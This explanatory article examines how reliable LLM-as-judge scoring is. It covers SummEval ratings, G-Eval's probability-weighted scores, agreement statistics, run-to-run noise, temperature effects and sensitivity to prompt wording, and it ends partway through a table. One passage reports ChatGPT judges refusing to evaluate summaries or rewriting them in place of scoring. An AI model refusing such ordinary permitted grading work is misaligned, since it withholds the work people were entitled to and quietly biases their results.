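# Do LLM-as-judge scores stay comparable when the judge model or the scoring prompt changes?

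## How does a language model score a summary?

LLM-as-a-judge means using a large language model (LLM), such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, to grade text that another program wrote. Researchers and companies grade summaries, essays and chat answers this way, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of grading 1,600 news summaries at $3.20 with ChatGPT and about $60 with one human annotator. ROUGE, the older automatic method, needs a human-written reference summary. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference, so a good summary that uses different words scores low.

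A judge consists of a model, the scoring prompt, the sampling settings and the code that reads a number out of the reply. Changing any of these creates a different judge. Providers update and withdraw models, and users edit their prompts, so scores from January and June can easily come from different judges. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which introduced one of the best-known LLM judges for summaries, lists among its method's limitations that model updates may cause "inconsistent evaluation results across different versions of the LLMs".

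### The summaries and their human ratings

Much of the evidence about such judges rests on one dataset, SummEval. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, picked 100 articles at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories, and gathered the summaries that 16 summarization models had written of each. Eight people rated every summary: three experts who had written about summarization, and five workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used a scale from 1 to 5 and rated four criteria separately:

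- Coherence: whether the sentences together form a well-organized whole.
- Consistency: whether the source article supports every statement.
- Fluency: whether the individual sentences are grammatical and readable.
- Relevance: whether the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest.

Later papers disagree on how many summaries this makes. The original paper reports 12,800 annotations, which at eight per summary gives 1,600. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) also state 1,600 in *Summarization Repository*, the page that accompanies the data. But the paper's table of human ratings lists 17 systems, and an update note on the data page records that the annotation file now covers "all models from paper". Seventeen systems times 100 articles gives 1,700, the count in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021). *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual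 Similarity* (2021) confirms that the original version had 16 systems. Both versions are still in use. Herserant and Guigue (2025) work with 1,600 summaries in *AllSummedUp*, while Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) have 1,700 in *Rating Roulette*.

### One summary, step by step

One SummEval article is about a row between the football pundit Paul Merson and the Tottenham midfielder Andros Townsend, who had come on as a substitute seven minutes before the end of a goalless draw with Burnley. In one model's summary, Merson comes on as the substitute, Townsend scores "the Tottenham midfielder" in the 89th minute, and the text ends with an invitation to click for Arsenal news. The three experts rated its coherence 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.33.

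Getting a language model to rate the same summary requires a prompt. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) breaks such prompts into four parts: a description of the task, the definition of the criterion, the text to be rated, and a closing line that elicits the rating. G-Eval follows this structure. Its coherence prompt begins with a statement that the model will be given one summary of a news article to rate on one metric. It then gives SummEval's definition of coherence, a short list of evaluation steps, the article, and the summary, in that order. The last line is a form with a blank after the word "Coherence" and an instruction to fill in scores only.

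The evaluation steps are G-Eval's addition, and a language model wrote them. Liu and colleagues gave the model the task description and the criterion, added the words "Evaluation Steps:" and let it continue. For coherence, it produced three steps, which were to read the article and find its key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues put these steps into the prompt for every summary. The second step includes coverage, which is part of relevance in SummEval, so the generated steps broaden the meaning of "coherence".

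The benefit of the steps was small in one test and uneven in another. With GPT-4 as the model, G-Eval's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. Chiang and Lee repeated the comparison with a June 2023 version of ChatGPT's model and found that the steps raised the correlation for coherence (from 0.34 to 0.45), consistency and relevance but lowered it for fluency (from 0.36 to 0.32). They attribute the uneven benefit to the fact that the steps often merely paraphrase the criterion.

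Given the completed prompt, the model writes its score one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one according to the temperature setting. At temperature 0, the software takes the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same judge can give the same summary a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next.

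Finally, code has to turn the reply into a number. This is easy when the reply is a single digit. Other prompts produce a sentence of reasoning before the score, or a letter from A to E, as in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023). Some replies contain no score. Gao and colleagues saw ChatGPT refuse to evaluate, write a new summary, or continue the one it was given. They marked such replies as missing.

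Missing replies made up about 1% at most, but dropping them can still bias a system's average. One of the refusals that Gao and colleagues print describes the summary as inaccurate and incoherent and includes a request for a better one, so it is effectively a low score. If 99 summaries average 3.5 and the hundredth deserves a 1, leaving out the hundredth raises the system's average from 3.475 to 3.5. That 0.025-point change is small, but the systems BART (4.18) and Pegasus (4.16) differ by only 0.02 points in SummEval's human coherence ratings.

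### G-Eval's probability-weighted score

Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with taking the digit at face value. On some tasks one digit, often the 3, dominates the replies. And models usually answer in whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals, so a great many summaries tie. G-Eval therefore uses the probabilities of all the possible ratings and computes their weighted sum:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

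A model might assign a summary a probability of 0.05 for a rating of 1, 0.40 for a 2, 0.45 for a 3, 0.10 for a 4 and 0 for a 5. The score is the average rating weighted by these probabilities, 0.05 + 0.80 + 1.35 + 0.40 = 2.60. If another summary has probabilities of 0.10 for a 2, 0.60 for a 3 and 0.30 for a 4, its score is 3.20. A judge that reports only the most probable rating would give both summaries a 3.

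The formula can be implemented in different ways. A model may put some probability on tokens that are not ratings, such as the first word of an explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) handles this by dividing each rating's probability by the total for all five ratings. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which has GPT-4o score chat answers from 0 to 100, gives the formula as a plain sum without the division. If the five ratings hold only 90% of the probability and their plain sum is 2.20, the division raises the score to 2.44. The model and prompt are the same, so this difference of about a quarter of a point comes entirely from the code.

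GPT-4's token probabilities were not available in 2023, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running each prompt 20 times at temperature 1 and counting the ratings. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) still uses 20 runs at temperature 1, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average of 20 whole-number ratings can only be a multiple of 0.05. For the invented summary above, whose exact score is 2.60, that average would typically be off by about 0.16. This sampling error is one source of run-to-run noise, the differences between passes of an unchanged judge.

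The Merson summary appears in both G-Eval's explanatory figure and the paper by Gao and colleagues, so it has several coherence scores. The experts' average is 1.33, and G-Eval's figure shows 2.59. Gao and colleagues got a 2 from ChatGPT with a bare prompt and a 1 after adding definitions of the four criteria. One summary is weak evidence, and the number in G-Eval's figure may be only illustrative, but the scores differ by more than 1.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

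### From single summaries to systems

People usually want to know which summarization system is better, so they average each system's scores over many articles. SummEval uses 100. Its experts' average coherence ratings ranged from 2.28 for the weakest system to 4.18 for the best. Their consistency ratings were much closer together, with 12 of the 17 systems in the table between 4.8 and 5.0.

The scores discussed so far are pointwise, meaning that the judge rates each text on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the judge instead sees two summaries of the same article and picks the better one. Gao and colleagues used a prompt with little more than the question of which summary is better, followed by the article and the two candidates. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* adds the option of a tie and runs each comparison twice, swapping the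 summaries' positions, because a model may favour whichever text carries a particular label. To compare two systems, the paper gives a system one point for each summary that wins and half a point for each tie, then adds up the points over 100 articles.

Their figures also indicate how reliable averages are. They used pointwise ChatGPT ratings to make the same kind of comparison for all 66 pairings of 12 systems, and the judge picked the same winner as the human experts in 58.5 pairings on average. Among the 11 pairings that the experts had rated closest, it agreed with them in 7. Direct pairwise verdicts did no better on those 11, agreeing in 6.5.

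A pairwise verdict has no score level that could drift. If a new judge is harsher, it is presumably harsher on both texts, so the better one can still win. However, the verdict applies only to those two texts. With pointwise scores, a team can rate a new system in June and compare the result with a score from January without rating the old summaries again, provided that the judge has stayed the same or the team can correct for the change.

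### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually check a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose people rank five summaries A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and a judge ranks them A, B, C, E, D. Two summaries are each one place off, and Spearman's correlation is 0.9. Kendall's correlation compares the order of each pair of summaries. Five summaries form ten pairs, and the judge orders nine as the people did and reverses one, so the result is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the judge's scores and the human ratings follow a straight line when plotted against each other.

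These correlation coefficients are not interchangeable, and papers differ in which they report. As Herserant and Guigue point out, SummEval used Kendall, while G-Eval's headline figure of 0.514 is a Spearman correlation. Later attempts to reproduce that figure have only partly matched it. Tied scores also complicate comparisons. G-Eval with GPT-4 had a higher Kendall correlation without probability weighting (0.446) than with it (0.418). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many ties among the unweighted whole-number scores, since ties count as neither agreement nor disagreement.

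Agreement with experts depends even more on whether the comparison uses individual summaries or system averages. Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's coherence scores had a Spearman correlation with expert scores of 0.56 for individual summaries and 0.83 for system averages. Averaging cancels many of the errors on single texts, so a judge can rank systems fairly well even if its scores for individual summaries are unreliable.

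A different question is whether two raters give the same ratings, beyond what luck would produce. Haldar and Hockenmaier have a good example. Two raters label summaries as consistent or inconsistent, and both choose the same label 95% of the time. Even if they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the summaries. An observed agreement of 90% looks high and is slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

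alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha here is 1 − 10 / 9.5, or about −0.05. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 0.8 is a common threshold for good reliability. If the raters had agreed on 95% of the summaries, alpha would still be only 0.47. On scales such as 1 to 5, alpha can give more weight to large gaps between ratings than to small ones.

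By this measure, SummEval's human ratings are themselves not a very reliable standard. Fabbri and colleagues report agreement of 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts in their first round. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round, in which they saw each other's ratings and rechecked those that were far apart. The crowd's average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) applied the same four criteria to summaries in several languages and found agreement close to zero among its annotators.

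The standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of the scores from their average, is useful for describing how far a judge's scores have shifted. The scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of 1.41, so a drop of half a point is about a third of a standard deviation. The scores 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the same drop is about three and a half standard deviations, and the best summary would then score lower than the worst one did before.

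### Three meanings of "comparable"

Scores from two judges are comparable in the strictest sense if both judges give each text the same score. A weaker sense requires only that both rank the texts in the same order, and a still weaker one that both sets of scores distinguish good texts from bad. The table shows five invented scores from a January judge and three ways a June judge's scores might differ.

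| Summary | January | June: uniform shift | June: reordering | June: loss of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| C | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| D | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| E | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Spearman with January | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

In the uniform shift, every score falls by 0.8, so the judge's severity, meaning how low or high it scores on average, has changed. The summaries stay in the same order and all three correlations with the January scores are 1, even though the two judges disagree on every summary. Alpha, calculated with squared differences as the measure of disagreement, reflects this disagreement and is a little above 0.5. The shift doesn't affect someone who only wants the best of the five summaries, but someone who publishes every summary that scores at least 3.5 would publish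 three in January and one in June.

The reordering is harder to spot because the average is 3.5 in both months, so a team that tracks only the average would miss that the best summary changed from A to B. When the judge loses resolution, the average rises, and the correlation of 0.71 comes entirely from E. The judge no longer gives A and D different scores, although they were 1.5 points apart in January.

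A good correlation with human ratings does not show whether a judge's scores run higher or lower than another's. Two judges could both reach G-Eval's correlation of 0.514 on SummEval even if one scored every summary a full point lower than the other.

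## Do two runs of the same judge agree?

A summary can score 4 in January and 3 in June even if nobody has changed the judge. A new model or an edited prompt therefore has a demonstrable effect only if scores change more than they do between two runs of the old judge.

### Repeated ratings of the same summaries

Haldar and Hockenmaier gave three judges the same summaries three times, with the same prompt and settings, including a temperature of 0.6. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on text generated by its reasoning model R1. All three are open-weight, and the researchers ran them on their own server, so no provider could have swapped the model between runs.

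The first task came from SummaC, a benchmark of about 5,200 test summaries. The judge labeled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source article. Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for the DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen3. How often two runs disagree at a given alpha depends on how common each label is. If a judge used both labels equally often, two runs would disagree on about a third of the summaries at an alpha of 0.33 and about a tenth at 0.79, compared with half if the labels were random.

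More runs gave about the same alphas, as expected, since alpha measures how well single runs agree and extra runs only make the estimate more precise. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried adding ten labelled examples to the prompt, asking the model to think step by step, and doing both. Each alpha fell by less than 0.02.

On SummEval, where the judges rated each criterion from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek model and Qwen3 each agreed well with themselves on coherence and consistency but very poorly on fluency. Fluency was also the only criterion on which Llama 3.1 was the most reliable of the three. However, alpha can be low even when a judge's ratings barely change between runs. If a judge gives almost every summary a 4 for fluency, a few stray 5s are enough to push alpha towards zero.

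Early evidence showed less agreement between runs for GPT judges. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) repeatedly sampled SummEval ratings from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. These ratings agreed less with each other (alpha of 0.587) than the human experts' ratings did (0.659). Haldar and Hockenmaier found that repeated ratings from their judges mostly agreed more than ratings from different human raters. The two studies used different models, prompts and settings, so both results can be right.

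Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to the humans, because they compare a judge's agreement with itself to the agreement between two experts, who may have different ideas of what coherence is. The equivalent human test would have the same expert rate the same summary again some weeks later, but SummEval contains no such data.

### GPT judges in 2026

Current GPT models are more consistent, at least on some tasks. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) had models score conversations with a prompt from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. At temperature 1, agreement between runs was about 0.94 for GPT-5.4 and 0.89 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT models tested. These figures are Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as alpha does. The task may explain part of the difference from GPT-4's 0.587, because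 fixed criteria for a conversation may be easier to apply than "coherence".

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two older, smaller GPT models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 tasks, such as writing, coding and maths, with two answers to each. Each judge compared the two answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10, all at temperature 1. The flip rate, which is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6%.

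That average combines easy and hard comparisons. The median flip rate per task was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and their verdicts never changed on 8 and 10 of the 29 tasks, respectively. But each judge had flip rates above 20% on 8 tasks. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict only 44% of the time, which is possible because ties count as a third outcome.

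The flip rate understates how often two runs disagree. With a flip rate of 20% and no ties, two runs give different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. Other features of the experiment inflate the noise. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality (they averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10) and shuffled which answer came first. Some judges favour the first answer they read, so some flips come from the changed order and would not occur between identical runs.

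Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the two effects separately. They ran 17 judges three to five times at temperature 0 and switched off response caching, since a provider that returns a saved reply would make any judge look perfectly consistent. The texts were chat answers from MT-Bench, where the reference is human preference, and answers from JudgeBench, where one of the two is objectively correct. The results for the GPT judges they accessed through OpenAI's service were:

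| Judge | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench | Alpha between runs, JudgeBench | Verdict changes when answers swap places, MT-Bench | Verdict changes when answers swap places, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.896 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 0.891 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.868 | 13.7% | 19.6% |

All four judges usually give the same verdict when rerun, and the newer models are not consistently better at this. Changing the order of the answers affects verdicts far more than rerunning the judge. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini changed 38% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, although about 94% of its verdicts in repeated runs matched the majority verdict.

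Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested their judges on MT-Bench and got much lower alphas of 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Their best judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Norman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model from the same family. Different settings probably explain most of this difference, since a smaller model is unlikely to be so much steadier by itself. Norman and colleagues used temperature 0 and suppressed the model's reasoning, whereas Haldar and Hockenmaier sampled at 0.6 from a model that reasons before it answers. A reliability figure for Qwen 3 or GPT-5.4 therefore means little without the settings used.

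### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical scores

The same prompt often produces different replies even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at temperature 0 and found flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though some of these flips may again come from the order of the answers. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score answers from a company's question-answering system. Scores varied substantially even at temperature 0, most of all for completeness. Lowering the temperature made scores from GPT-4o and Gemini more consistent but had little or no consistent effect on the Anthropic models.

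The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and a different batch size can change the order of the operations, which changes the resulting probabilities by tiny amounts.

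Usually this makes no difference, because one token is clearly the most probable. But suppose a judge gives the rating 3 a probability of 0.4501 and the rating 4 a probability of 0.4499. A tiny change reverses their order, and the score jumps by a whole point. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found changed verdicts at temperature 0 in a comparison of safety judges, and attributes them to the model having rated the two options almost equally, so such a flip is a sign of a near-tie. G-Eval's probability-weighted score largely avoids the problem if the model answers with the rating straight away, because moving 0.0002 of probability from one rating to the next changes the weighted score by only 0.0002. But if the judge writes out its reasoning first, one different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different score.

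People also run judges at a higher temperature than they think. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined safety-testing code from Japan's AI Safety Institute that asks a model for pass/fail verdicts. The code did not set a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some borderline items split almost evenly. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still flipped, even when Tamba restricted the model to its most probable token at each step. Most texts are easier to judge than these seven and would flip far less often.

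On some newer models, users cannot always set the temperature to 0. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting, and *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* reports that GPT-5.4's temperature could be adjusted only with reasoning switched off. Teams that use these models as judges with reasoning on therefore have to accept some sampling noise.

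Whether giving up sampling costs accuracy is less clear. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared their judges' SummaC labels with the human ones, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones:

| Judge | One run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
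| DeepSeek model | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

They conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance. The evidence is weak, because the drops are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, and none is larger than the standard deviation between runs. The gains from a majority vote are clearer, at between 1.2 and 2.5 points.

### What averaging does

A majority vote works for labels. For numerical scores, the equivalent is to run the judge several times and take the average. Random errors partly cancel, and the variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) falls in proportion to the number of runs. Educational researchers use a measure called dependability to express how much of the variation in the averaged scores reflects differences between the texts:

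dependability = item variance / (item variance + run variance / k)

Item variance is how much the texts' long-run average scores differ, run variance is how much one text's score varies between runs, and k is the number of runs. If the item variance is 0.6 and the run variance is 0.3, one run has a dependability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67. Averaging three runs raises it to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3/3) = 0.86, and averaging ten raises it to 0.95, so the first few repetitions bring most of the benefit.

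The dependability of a judge's scores also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single score from 1 to 10 had a run variance of about 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Because all the answers were good, the item variance was only about 0.44, and the dependability of one run was 0.55. With the same noise but answers of very mixed quality, with an item variance of 2, dependability would have been 0.85. A judge that can tell good summaries from bad ones may therefore be too noisy to tell which of two good summarization systems is better.

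Averaging over many texts also reduces noise, and teams that compare systems do this anyway. With a run variance of 0.3 and independent errors, one system's average over 100 summaries has a standard deviation of about 0.055 points between runs. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.077, so noise alone would produce a difference of less than about 0.15 points 95% of the time. A drop of 0.5 between January and June would be far outside that range, but the gap of 0.02 between BART and Pegasus in SummEval's human coherence ratings would be too small to distinguish from noise.

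*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, found little of this noise in system averages. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored 9,045 answers from each of three systems five times at temperature 0.7. Between 10% and 14% of the answers got different scores in different runs. But no system's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the closest two systems were 0.027 apart.

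A coarse ranking can likewise survive noise in single scores. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge rate 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation between ratings of the same response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The Spearman correlation between the average ratings and the intended levels stayed at about 0.88. This was an easy test because the responses came from three widely separated levels and the correlation used averages of five ratings.

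Pairwise verdicts need more repetitions when the texts are close. Yagubyan took the majority of all 50 verdicts as the reference and calculated how often a smaller number of runs would reproduce it. One run matched it 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 runs, and 95% took 11. On the 15 hardest tasks, even 90% took 15 runs, and 50 were not enough for 95%. For pairs this close, reporting a tie may be more honest than running the judge more times.

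Averaging repeated ratings can raise or lower a judge's agreement with people. Stureborg and colleagues compared single GPT-4 ratings at temperature 0 with averages of ten ratings at temperature 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, averaging raised the Kendall correlation with the SummEval experts from 0.339 to 0.397, probably in part because it produced fewer ties. On a scale from 1 to 10, the correlation fell from 0.428 to 0.389. The higher temperature may have reduced the correlation by more than averaging increased it.

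### Stable scores can still be wrong

Dependability doesn't measure errors that a judge repeats in every run. If a judge rates every summary one point too low, neither the item variance nor the run variance changes, so its dependability can still be close to 1.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested how consistently 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen family score the same essays across repeated runs. Each judge scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times at temperature 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1000. Nine judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two.

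The scores were much more consistent between runs than they were accurate. The panel's run variance was 1,877, so a judge's scores for one essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points between runs, or 25 points for the average of three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 189 points lower on average than the human reference, and its typical error (root mean square) was 243 points with three runs. If its run variance was the same as the panel's, its error would have been about 246 points with a single run and about 242 with infinitely many.

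The human scores for these essays came from websites that correct practice exams, so they are not a perfect standard. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each rated by two trained people. On three of the four sets, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two people were from each other. On the set with the largest gap, the judge typically differed from the human scores by 3.54 points, while the two people typically differed from each other by 1.88.

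For each of the 11 judges that Sunkavalli could still test, the average score differed by at most 9 points out of 1,000 between temperature 0 and temperature 0.7, so sampling noise had little effect on how harshly they scored. But the temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. Much of the noise that averaging removes therefore comes from the user's choice of a high temperature.

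In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, scores also varied more between judges than between runs of the same judge. The standard deviation of a score over ten runs of one judge was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the metric. Across three judges, it was between 0.100 and 0.221. Running each judge more often would make its average more precise but would not reduce the differences between judges.

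Majority voting has the same weakness, because whatever misled a model on its first vote is still there on the second. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. They sampled repeated votes at temperature 0.7 and calculated the correlation between the errors, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 if all votes are right or wrong together. The correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for models from the Chinese company MiniMax. If a judge picks the better of two answers 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. With a correlation of 0.95, a majority of three would still be right only about 70% of the time.

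For the smallest Qwen3 judge, accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge was wrong more often than right. Independent errors would have reduced its accuracy to about 0.43 with five votes. The LLMBar results across all of Yang and colleagues' single-model juries, in which every vote comes from the same judge, are better evidence. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for predictions that used the measured correlation.

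Shared errors also explain why voting helped Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges more than it helps some newer ones. Their Llama and DeepSeek judges often changed their labels between runs, so a vote could correct errors that appeared in only a minority of runs. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an agreement of about 0.97 between runs, and that combining more runs raised its agreement with the human scores only from 0.714 to 0.720. Yang and colleagues also tried juries of different models, which were again less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

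## What does revising the scoring prompt change?

Editing a scoring prompt can change a judge's average score, its ranking of texts or systems, and its correlation with human ratings. Any of these can change without the others. If every score rises by the same amount, only the average changes. If two systems of nearly equal quality swap places, the ranking changes, but the correlation with human ratings may barely change. Research on scoring prompts mostly reports correlations, because the aim is usually to find the prompt whose scores best match people's. The average and the ranking matter more to a team comparing January's scores with June's.

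### Wording of the criteria

Lee, Bahukhandi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Dataset-scale and Feature-oriented Evaluation of Text Summarization*, tested how much the definition of a criterion affects scores. They had GPT-3.5 rate 599 summaries from 1 to 5 for sentiment, readability and truthfulness, with three prompts for each criterion. One prompt gave no definition, another added a short one in everyday language, and the longest also described what each score means. They then calculated the variance of the three scores each summary received on each criterion. In a separate experiment on sentiment and readability, they ran the prompt with the short definition ten times, which shows how much scores vary when the prompt stays the same.

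| Criterion | Three definitions, temperature 0 | Ten runs, temperature 0 | Three definitions, temperature 1 | Ten runs, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.192 | 0.057 | 0.222 | 0.334 |
| Readability | 0.104 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.191 |

At temperature 0, the variance between definitions was three to four times the variance between runs, so the definition clearly affected the scores. At temperature 1, ten runs of one prompt varied more than the scores from three prompts. The definitions may still have had an effect, but one score per prompt was too noisy to show it. The variances also don't show whether a longer definition made the judge harsher or changed how it ranked the summaries.

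Some change is reasonable here, because the definitions differ in content. The longest readability prompt ties each score to the kind of reader who could follow the text, while the shortest doesn't mention readers. Subasic, Levert and colleagues tried to keep the meaning constant in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each judging prompt and ran all five versions with five models at near-zero temperature. Five identical runs of one prompt had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 over all models and task types and 0.42 for GPT-4o, though the paper also gives an overall figure of 0.24. Human annotators given the same sets of instructions reached 0.80.

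However, some of the paraphrases ask for something slightly different. One prompt asks whether a chat reply is understandable, and its paraphrase asks whether the reply is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful person might answer yes to the first and no to the second. The people who checked the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. Part of the disagreement that Subasic and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from correct answers to slightly different questions.

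The paraphrases had almost no effect on agreement with people. On three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording's Pearson correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the default wording's. A researcher who checked only this correlation would conclude that wording doesn't matter. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, therefore measures how often a judge makes the same decision under two wordings of an instruction, whether or not the decision is right.

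Rewording the scoring prompt also changed how systems ranked on some tasks. Subasic and colleagues compared four systems on 100 texts per task, with the judge model fixed. On SummEval, the rankings from different wordings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.64, and two of the four paraphrases put a different system first. The correlation was only 0.18 on factual questions from the dataset SQuAD, while the ranking never changed on one set of everyday dialogues. Agreement on individual scores showed the opposite pattern, with kappa between wordings higher for the correctness of answers (0.47) than for open-ended chat replies (0.28). This is probably because the four systems were about equally good at the factual questions, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them.

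Pairwise verdicts also depend on wording. Yagubyan compared a standard prompt with one that asked for a "fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. Over 20 trials per question, the two prompts led to the same majority verdict on 8 of 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 7 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. Chance may account for one or two of the reversals, since there were only ten questions and some were already borderline.

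Making the scoring criteria more detailed does little to improve a judge's agreement with people. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) compared three prompts on eight datasets: a generic request for a quality score, a prompt that named the criterion, and a full rubric that defined every score. GPT-4-Turbo's average Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the named criterion and 0.469 with the rubric. On SummEval, the averages across judges were 0.345, 0.369 and 0.376. A team that replaces a criterion's name with a full rubric could therefore see no improvement in the correlation even if the judge's scores have changed.

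Much larger changes appear in an early test on SummEval. Gao and colleagues started with a bare prompt that asked GPT-3.5 to rate four criteria. They first added definitions, then added a short list of steps (read the article, read the summary, rate it) and a request to imagine being a human annotator. In another variant, they added only a system message to the bare prompt. This message, a general instruction that precedes the conversation, described the model as a human annotator. The table shows Spearman correlations with the experts.

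| Prompt | Coherence, summaries | Coherence, systems | Consistency, summaries | Consistency, systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.561 | 0.832 | 0.435 | 0.833 |
| With definitions | 0.568 | 0.802 | 0.471 | 0.786 |
| With definitions and steps | 0.501 | 0.338 | 0.338 | −0.149 |
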